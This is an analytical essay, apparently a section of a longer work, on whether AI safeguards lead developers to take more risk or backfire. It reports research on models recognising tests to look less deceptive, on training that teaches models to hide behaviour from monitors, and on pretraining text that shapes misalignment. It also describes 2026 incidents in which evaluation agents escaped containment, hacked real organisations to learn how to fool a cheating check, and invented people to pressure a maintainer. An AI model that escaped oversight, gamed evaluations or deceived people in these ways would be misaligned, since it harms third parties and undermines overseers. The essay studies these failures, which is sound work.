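The offsets vary too much to support a general rule that people cancel every gain in safety. Seat belts are particularly hard to reconcile with homeostasis theory, which predicts that deaths per head would return to their earlier level. They did not. Hirschman's expectation that measures usually keep some of their benefit fits the evidence better, although the taxi trial is an exception if one counts only crashes, and the highways are an exception if one counts only congestion.

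### What the rates cannot show

These measures are not a random sample. Researchers tend to evaluate programmes that someone has paid to test and that produce countable results. They may also choose a measure because they suspect it backfires, which would make reversals look too common. An agency may prefer not to publish evidence that its programme did harm, which would make reversals look too rare, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

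A low rate of reversal is also hard to distinguish from chance. Under the usual statistical test, about 2.5% of evaluations of programmes that have no effect will falsely show significant harm. In 500 such evaluations, that would be 12 or 13 false reversals. But a small trial can miss real harm. If a programme raises the share of participants who offend from 40% to 45%, a trial with 100 people in each group will usually find no significant difference.

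Many evaluations also end too soon to detect slow effects. A trial of penicillin in 1943 would have found a large benefit within weeks, years before resistance became common. Even a longer trial might have missed the harm, because resistant bacteria can spread from treated patients to untreated ones. If both groups become harder to cure, comparing them would not show the harm.

When disasters are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a safety measure has made them more likely. This matters most for the hazardous systems that worried Perrow. Suppose a new safety device doubles the chance of a serious reactor accident from 1 in 250 to 1 in 125 per year of operation. Over 100 reactor-years, there would still be a 45% chance of no accident, in which case the device would appear harmless.

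## Whether better safeguards lead AI developers to take more risk

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to make AI systems less harmful, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, testing it for safety or restricting its release. Some people who work on AI safety worry that developers will respond to safeguards by taking more risk, as the Munich taxi drivers did with antilock brakes. A company that trusts its safeguards might release a more capable system, or release the same one sooner. The evidence is mainly arguments, mathematical models and one online experiment. It can show when developers are likely to take more risk, but not how much risk they have added so far.

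### False security and hidden problems

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could do harm. A technique for detecting whether a model is scheming might work well but give people "a false sense of security". They might then move on to other problems too early, or go ahead with systems they would otherwise have held back. The technique might also fail after drawing researchers away from an approach that would have worked.

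Karnofsky presents these as possibilities rather than findings, and he still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife co-founded the company, but these remarks cast doubt on his own work too.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) describes a harm that could occur even if every safeguard works exactly as its developers believe, whereas false security requires people to overestimate a safeguard. Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy a system with an unsolved legible problem, but they may deploy one with a problem they do not understand. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

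Suppose researchers need three years to solve a visible problem and five to solve a hidden one. If leaders deploy the system as soon as they see no open problem, it runs for two years with the hidden problem unsolved. If extra funding lets researchers solve the visible problem in one year, the system runs for four years with the hidden problem unsolved.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists hidden problems, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to reason well about philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders then have a reason to wait.

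One reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that researchers who make AI more capable could defend themselves the same way, since their work also does harm only if someone deploys the result too early. He also considers an objection he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. For example, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings of a model's answers to train it, may teach developers things they will need to align much more capable systems.

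A more serious difficulty is that leaders may not wait for visible problems to be solved either, and Dai's argument holds only to the extent that they do. Competition could lead them to deploy a system despite a well-understood chance of catastrophe. If they will deploy after two years regardless, solving a visible problem in one year instead of three removes a danger without changing the deployment date.

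### Uneven adoption, faster progress and later failures

Safety methods could also change which company leads the industry. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are level, and only the careful one adopts new tests, which slow its work by a tenth. The reckless company pulls ahead and attracts more investment. It can also use its better models to speed up its research, so its lead grows. If the danger depends mostly on the leading company, the tests have made matters worse, even though the company that used them became safer. This resembles selection more than risk compensation, because neither company becomes less careful.

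The argument assumes that safety measures are voluntary and put the companies that adopt them at a disadvantage. Karnofsky thinks that a company can often gain a lot of safety for a small loss of performance, and that competitors will copy measures that burden them little. A law that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage, though it would have to be well designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. In this model, weak regulation can backfire, but suitable safety standards for both the creator and the specialists lead to greater safety and better performance than either no regulation or regulation of only one of them.

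Safety research can also increase danger by making AI more capable, even if no one feels safer or accepts more risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of improving an AI system's understanding of the world, which makes unintended consequences less likely but also makes the system more capable in general. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects capabilities as well as safety.

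Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards could be harmful because they postpone failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so a fall that would have broken a few bones will probably kill her. If an AI system is certain to fail eventually and keeps getting more powerful, a safeguard that delays the first failure makes that failure worse. The philosophers do not extend this argument to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not obviously make them more dangerous later.

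The conclusion depends heavily on how likely the failure is. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of damage, and a safeguard delays it until it would do 100. If the failure is certain either way, the safeguard increases the damage tenfold. But if the safeguard also has a 95% chance of preventing the failure entirely, expected damage falls from 10 units to 5.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become that reliable, because fallible people write the rules and the code, and each step towards perfect control is harder than the last. They add that a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not show that a catastrophic one is certain. Developers can also limit the damage when a system fails.

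Anthony DiGiovanni collects several warnings of this kind in *Quotes*. He doubts that anyone can weigh these harms against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad overall without making "an arbitrary call". In one of his examples, from a conversation between Helen Toner and interviewer Rob Wiblin, having only a few AI companies may make it easier to keep AI under human control, but it also puts great power in the hands of a few people. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, and well-informed people's estimates range from 0.1% to 50%.

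This uncertainty weakens confident claims that safety work does harm as much as claims that it does good, so it is not a reason for pessimism. The uncertainty also depends on how far ahead one looks. Karnofsky thinks a project is barely more likely than not to help if one counts its effects over billions of years, but he accepts that odds of 60 to 40 are more reasonable when people hope for a narrower effect. An even narrower question is whether a safeguard makes a catastrophe less likely when a particular system is deployed, and a simple model can show what the answer depends on.

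### A model with one developer

Imagine a developer with no rivals whose system will either cause an existential catastrophe as soon as it is deployed or prove safe. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that other people have done. Let *C* measure how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, in units of benefit to the developer. The probability of survival is:

P = e^(−C/S)

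Here *e* is about 2.718. Survival is certain if *C* is zero, and otherwise becomes less likely as *C* rises and more likely as *S* rises. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise *P* × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* raises the value of survival in proportion to 1/(*C* + *k*), but lowers the probability of survival in proportion to 1/*S*. The developer keeps increasing *C* until these two effects are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, the developer deploys nothing.

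The table sets *k* at 1. In the last two columns, the developer cannot raise *C* above 1, however safe the system is.

| Safety work (*S*) | *C* with no limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

Without the limit, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 leads the developer to triple *C*, because each increase in capability now adds less risk. Survival falls from 61% to 47%. If the developer had left *C* at 1, the extra safety work would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead the chance rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%. The developer's choice is still sound by its own standards, since its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

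The result depends on *k*. If the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is 0 and survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do, a 100% offset as in Wilde's theory. When *k* is positive, as it probably is in most cases, the reversal occurs because a developer with something to lose holds back until safety work makes the gamble attractive. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototype, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

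With the limit, extra safety work stops causing harm once *S* reaches 2. The developer is already doing everything it wants, so it cannot take more risk in response to further safety work, and survival rises to 78% and then 90%. The same happened in aviation once flying became common. Airlines have little to gain from flying more recklessly, so safer aeroplanes have led to fewer crashes per flight.

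Safety work therefore backfires in this model only if fear of accidents is what holds the developer back. Making heroin safer might backfire in this way. Heroin causes fewer deaths than alcohol, presumably because its dangers keep most people away. If it were as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol and cause more deaths.

The model can also represent Karnofsky's false sense of security. Suppose *S* is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, and there is no limit on *C*. The developer chooses a *C* of 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. Correcting the developer's estimate of the danger would raise survival without making the system safer.

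### Replies to the model

The formula for survival is an assumption, but other formulas, such as *S* ÷ (*C* + *S*), give similar results. The original formula makes every positive level of *C* dangerous. It can still allow for uses of AI that pose no threat of catastrophe if a *C* of zero stands for the most capable system that is completely safe, rather than for no AI.

A more important omission from the model is timing. A company needs months or years to build a more capable system in response to new safeguards, and until then the safeguards reduce the danger. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect. If companies' plans haven't changed a month after a researcher publishes a safety technique, they may still change later. The model also assumes the developer does no safety work of its own. A real company might do less safety work because outsiders are doing more, which would cancel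 part of the benefit even if the company released nothing more dangerous.

The main reply is that fear of accidents may not restrain AI developers much. If they are already moving about as fast as they can, they are at the limit in the last two columns of the table, and safety work reduces risk as intended. In 2024 debates about the model, its defenders broadly accepted that this described the industry at the time. They expected this to change if AI systems came to offer enormous benefits and large risks, because developers would then have much more to gain by going further than their fear of accidents allowed.

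Even in such a future, much safety work might help by getting companies to agree on how large the danger is. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that five companies estimate this chance at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. If each company deploys when its own estimate is below 5%, the company with the 2% estimate deploys, even though the average estimate is correct. If better testing brings all the estimates to between 8% and 12%, no company deploys. The company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy, so bringing the estimates closer together can prevent a catastrophe even if it makes no system safer.

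This reply applies better to tests that reveal danger than to techniques that remove it. RLHF, for example, makes models more reliable, and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is conjecture, since nobody knows what those companies would have released without RLHF.

Making a moderately capable system safer does the most good if the developer was going to deploy that system anyway. Safety work that mainly makes a far more capable system acceptable is more likely to lead the developer to deploy it. A rule that limits capability as well as requiring safeguards prevents the developer from offsetting the added safety by increasing capability.

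### Adding rivals

A developer with rivals has another reason to take risks, because caution may let someone else win. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) list several models of such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Some of these models, including one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), concern how competition between countries can encourage risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

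The effect of a safeguard on a race between developers depends on how much performance they must give up to use it, as well as on how well it works. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their effort between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Subsidies that make rivals evenly matched encourage them to cut corners if safety requires giving up a lot of performance, but if it requires giving up little, they maintain high levels of safety even when evenly matched. Safeguards that barely reduce performance can therefore make a race less dangerous, which supports Karnofsky's case for developing them.

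Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to see how they behave in a race, and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game.

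The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Before starting, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played either.

The researchers later added the 10% version, and people in it made more unsafe choices than those in either of the other two. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing risk compensation, since players took more chances when unsafe development was less dangerous. But the extra risk-taking could hardly have made setbacks more likely overall. Suppose that players facing the 60% maximum choose unsafe development half the time, so that a winner has a 30% chance of a setback. Lowering the maximum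 to 10% would cut this chance to 5% if they played as before, and to 10% if they chose unsafe development in every round. More unsafe choices could therefore offset at most 20% of the reduction expected if players didn't change their behavior.

Players responded more clearly to their opponent's choices. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so the round before. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was weaker and just short of statistical significance. The evidence about falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe development in a round, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

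The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they caution against interpreting the associations as causal. The game also differs from AI development in that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. AI developers impose part of the danger on everyone else, which gives them less reason to be careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this shared danger in a model of three competing companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule.

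In this model, the delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. The companies initially devote 5% of their computing power to safety, and at that level a year of safety research reduces the later danger by almost two thirds. If every company raised this share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to about 54%, but slowing down would reduce it much more.

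According to Gan, the companies move this fast because each wants to win the commercial prize and ignores the danger its research imposes on the others. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and following the common rule, or 44% if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed other values.

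### Whether fear of accidents now limits developers

In the single-developer model, the current danger that AI companies will respond to better safeguards by taking more risk depends on how much they are holding back, and why. Better safeguards could speed up a company that is holding back over safety concerns, but not one that is going slowly because it lacks computing power or customers.

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said companies were developing AI as fast as they could. He thought many developers either did not believe in the risks or were willing to accept them, and he rejected the view that they all wanted to slow down but could not trust one another to do so. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry. If he is right, most developers are already moving nearly as fast as they can, so better safeguards could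 do little to speed them up.

Competition can keep even a worried company near that limit. Gan reports an objection from within the industry that a company may lose its commercial lead if it slows its research. In his model of three companies, when one adopts the pace that would suit all three, the other two slow down only part of the way, so one company's voluntary pledge achieves much less than a common rule.

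The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, does not set a common pace either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to controls and audits in four layers. Gan points out that they face no penalties and can still develop AI as fast as they like. He expects the audits to reduce risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. This suggests, though Gan does not say so, that the accord leaves companies free to use better safeguards as a reason to release more capable systems.

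Safety concerns may still delay particular releases, whatever sets the industry's overall pace. If a company holds back a profitable AI system solely because it failed a safety test, fear of accidents is restraining the company, and a new safeguard could bring the release forward. The views from 2024 and 2025 also concern less capable systems than today's. As systems become more valuable and more dangerous, more releases may depend on whether companies consider them safe enough. That is a prediction from the model, though, and a delayed release would not by itself show that safeguards increase risk.

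As with levees, whether a safeguard has raised or lowered the danger depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. A new model has a 3% chance, so the company withholds it until a new filter cuts the chance to 0.8%. If the company would otherwise never have released the model, the filter has raised the danger from zero to 0.8%. But if competition would soon have forced the release anyway, the filter has cut the danger from 3% to 0.8%.

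A fixed threshold could also make risk compensation routine. If the company builds a more capable model whenever a safeguard brings the danger below 1%, each new model's danger will stay near 1%, much as Wilde expected drivers to return to their target level of risk. Lowering the threshold as its safeguards improve would let the company keep more of the added safety.

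## Whether AI safeguards have caused the harms they were meant to prevent

Safeguards can also affect AI models directly, regardless of what developers decide to release. A model might learn bad behaviour from text that warns against it, or a safety instruction might make its answers worse. In 2026, models in safety tests broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Researchers have measured several of these effects and found some cases in which a safeguard appeared to cause the harm it was meant to prevent, but those cases come from small simulations and deserve little weight.

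### Warnings about AI in the training text

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. The text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from such text how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behaves that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and if it happens, people who warn about dangerous AI may help to create it.

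*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in tempting situations. In one set of these documents the AI took the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want, and in the other it behaved well.

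The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the new system follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system's goals. The artificial documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

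| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in the scenarios they covered and made no difference in the others. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rise means only that a slight preference for good behaviour disappeared. The fall from 45% to 9% is much larger, and it carried over to the held-back scenarios.

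Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further on examples of good conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version that had seen good examples in pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with extra documents about misaligned AI had done worse than the ordinary one before the further training, but now did better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. However, some versions that received such documents only towards the end of pretraining remained worse after the further training.

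The best evidence that existing text does harm is that results improved when the researchers removed it, by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. But the filter removed fiction and general discussion of AI as well as safety warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from the warnings. It also doesn't account for the warnings' effect on developers, who might have had less reason to build safeguards if nobody had written them.

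The experiment therefore suggests at most a partial offset, and it also suggests a remedy. A text can apparently describe the danger without making a model worse if it also shows an AI system avoiding it, since many of the helpful documents described a system that considered the misaligned action and rejected it. The helpful documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 points. All these results come from one training run per version and from two-option questions, which are weak evidence of what a much more capable model would do over a long task.

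### Training against deception

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. Covert behaviour fell sharply in tests, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

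Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 10% of the tests, so testers measure a rate of 18%. Training teaches it to recognise 80% of the tests but does not change its behaviour in real situations. The measured rate falls to 4%, an apparent improvement of more than three quarters, but the model is as deceptive as before in ordinary use, so the offset is 100%. Training that made the model more honest could produce the same fall in the measured rate.

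Researchers can look separately at the cases where the model's written reasoning shows no sign that it recognised the test. In the example, the rate in those cases would be 20% both before and after training, which would expose the failure. This check is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the tests it fails to recognise may differ in other ways from the ones it recognises.

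The training may therefore have had its full benefit, some of it, or none. It would have backfired only if the trained model acts covertly more often in real use than it did before training, and a lower rate in tests cannot show whether it does. More generally, training a model against a monitor may teach it to hide the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

### Safety instructions that appeared to backfire

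Safety instructions are easier to add than safety training, because a developer can place a few sentences of rules before every conversation without changing the model. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports that such rules can make groups of AI agents behave worse in some languages. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares the result with Wilde's risk homeostasis and Illich's account of medicine that harms patients.

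In each of his 1,584 simulations, ten agents played people confined to a residential facility, where an authority figure put them under growing pressure to accept sexual coercion. Fukui varied how many of the ten received an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. He scored each conversation on an index of "collective pathology":

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

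For each term, a program calculated the share of utterances that contained particular keywords or, for private thoughts, brackets or asterisks. Fukui then converted the three shares to a common scale.

In a study of 150 simulations, giving more agents the instruction lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. In a larger study of 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, the instruction worked as intended in eight languages and either raised the index or had no effect in the other eight.

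The Japanese result is weak evidence of a reversal. If the instruction did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 100. In his abstract, Fukui describes all four of his studies as preregistered, meaning he filed the plans in advance, but he lists registrations for only three, which don't include the study that found the Japanese reversal. He also ran 80 further simulations with three families of models. The benefit in English appeared in all three families, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

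Fukui's account of the method is also inconsistent. He writes in one passage that the safety instruction was in English whatever the language of the conversation, and in another that he translated it. An English instruction in a Japanese conversation could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The index is also a poor measure of harm. An agent that puts its thoughts in brackets raises the score without hurting anyone, and a keyword count can't reliably distinguish an agent that objects to a sexual demand from one that makes it.

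A safeguard also backfired in another experiment, though on a narrower measure. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, planted false claims in prompts to seven models, such as that SHA-256, a standard function designed to scramble data irreversibly, was reversible. When he added an instruction to think first and verify, more of the false claims appeared in the answers of six of the seven models. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the share rose from 56.7% to 78.7%.

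An answer can repeat a claim in order to dispute it, though, and an instruction to verify claims could make a model mention them more often. Aydin also reports two different increases for the worst-affected model, from 30.3% to 71.2% in one place and from 40% to 88% in another. He worked alone and mostly tested small models that are now out of date. In the same experiments, similar instructions reduced a different fault, falsely adopting a role or credentials, by at least 90% in every model. If his measurements are sound, the same kind of instruction can nearly eliminate one fault and worsen another, so developers would have to test each use separately.

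### Guardrails that predict what an agent will do

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing files or operating appliances. An action that looks safe may cause trouble several steps later, so some developers add a predictor that forecasts an action's consequences before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using these forecasts. In the advisory version, the agent could consult the forecast and ignore it. In the strict version, a guardrail blocked any action the forecast marked unsafe and required the agent to revise it.

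The researchers tested four models in simulations of digital office work and household tasks. The table shows how scores changed from no guardrail to the strict one. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Following safety rules in office work | Completing office work | Household tasks confirmed as completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
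| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

In office work, the strict guardrail made all four models follow the safety rules better, though three of them completed less of the work. In household tasks, only Gemini improved. GLM's fall of 7 points could be a reversal or chance. If each percentage rested on 200 tasks, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Gemini's gain of nearly 13 points would be much harder to attribute to chance.

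The advisory version helped less. It slightly lowered rule-following in office work for Qwen and GLM and slightly raised it for the other two models. The agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47% of the cases where they could, and usually changed their action afterwards, but those changes improved safety in at most a fifth of the cases the researchers assessed.

One reason is that the predictors missed many dangerous actions even when their overall accuracy was good. If 95 of 100 actions are safe, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents deliberately corrupted forecasts and found that some of the safety gain remained. The guardrail may therefore help partly by making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains.

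The strict guardrail also used about six times as much text processing per office task and three times as much per household task. The extra processing and the unfinished work are side effects. The household safety scores are too mixed to show whether the guardrail made models in general safer or less safe.

### Safety tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could attack computer systems. The model typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that models in such tests had acted against real organisations.

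OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained some private data there. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model. OpenAI's security monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

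OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI reports that others refused. The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and did not examine how the company had handled the incident.

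The agents had become stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scoring system would also check how they obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI reports that its own version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

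This detail resembles a revenge effect more closely than the escape does. Researchers had designed the check to discourage cheating, but expecting it led the agents to cheat on a far larger scale. If the agents had expected no check, they might have submitted the stolen answers and left Hugging Face alone, though the test scores would have been worthless.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

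The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison and cannot show that newer models behave better.

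A model that recognises a test for deception may behave better than it would in real life. In these incidents, however, the models attacked real organisations during tests, largely because they thought the targets were part of an exercise. Predicting how a model will behave therefore requires knowing what it thinks the test permits, as well as whether it believes it is being tested.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in late July in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

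Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates apply only to this test. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible by the intended route, but in others an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

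### Accident or revenge effect

The causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's found an open connection that nobody knew about, and AISI's used a connection the institute had provided. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says nobody was properly monitoring any of the tests.

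Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but this is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a critic's list of complaints. One concerns a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim the list says Anthropic later withdrew. The open connection alone doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI describes its own agents' behaviour as misaligned.

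The containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were ordinary accidents rather than revenge effects, because the barriers simply failed. The testing as a whole, however, was meant to keep AI models from attacking computer systems, and it led models to attack some. In this respect it resembles the Fermi 1 reactor, where a part meant to limit a meltdown caused one.

Unlike the part at Fermi 1, the tests also partly served their purpose. They showed that agents could organise themselves in large numbers, deceive real people without being told to, and persist for days on impossible tasks. Developers can use this knowledge before they release similar models. If testing prevented 100 attacks a year by released models but caused 4, the offset would be 4%. Airbags similarly killed a few people while saving many more. Nobody can calculate the real figure for testing, because nobody knows how many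 attacks it has prevented.

The incidents also do not show that the safeguards on released models are harmful, because the testers had switched many of them off to find out what the models could do at their most capable. The evidence on how those safeguards would have performed comes from the companies' assessments of their own products. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that the monitoring system it had after the incident, which may be better than the one it had before, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

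Testers can reduce the danger of a test without losing the information it provides. AISI now plans to monitor its tests as they run and to require testers to justify internet access. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The same test can become more dangerous when it is run on a more capable model.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

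Experiments in which safeguards backfired should be weighed against those in which they worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how AI systems were asked to invent training methods and data to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to prompts that get around its safety rules. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

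The improvement also appeared on a benchmark that the AI systems had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because a method can improve a test score without improving behaviour. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also devised methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did less well. But they had at most eight hours and could not refine their methods against the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people could achieve with more time.

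None of the ten safeguards made its target fault worse, which is encouraging, but reversals could still be common. Even if a quarter of all safeguards backfired, a random sample of ten would include no reversals about 6% of the time. These ten were also not a random sample. They were the best methods the AI systems found for each fault, so any that backfired would have been excluded. The result shows that safeguards don't necessarily worsen the known faults they target, but not how often an untested safeguard would.

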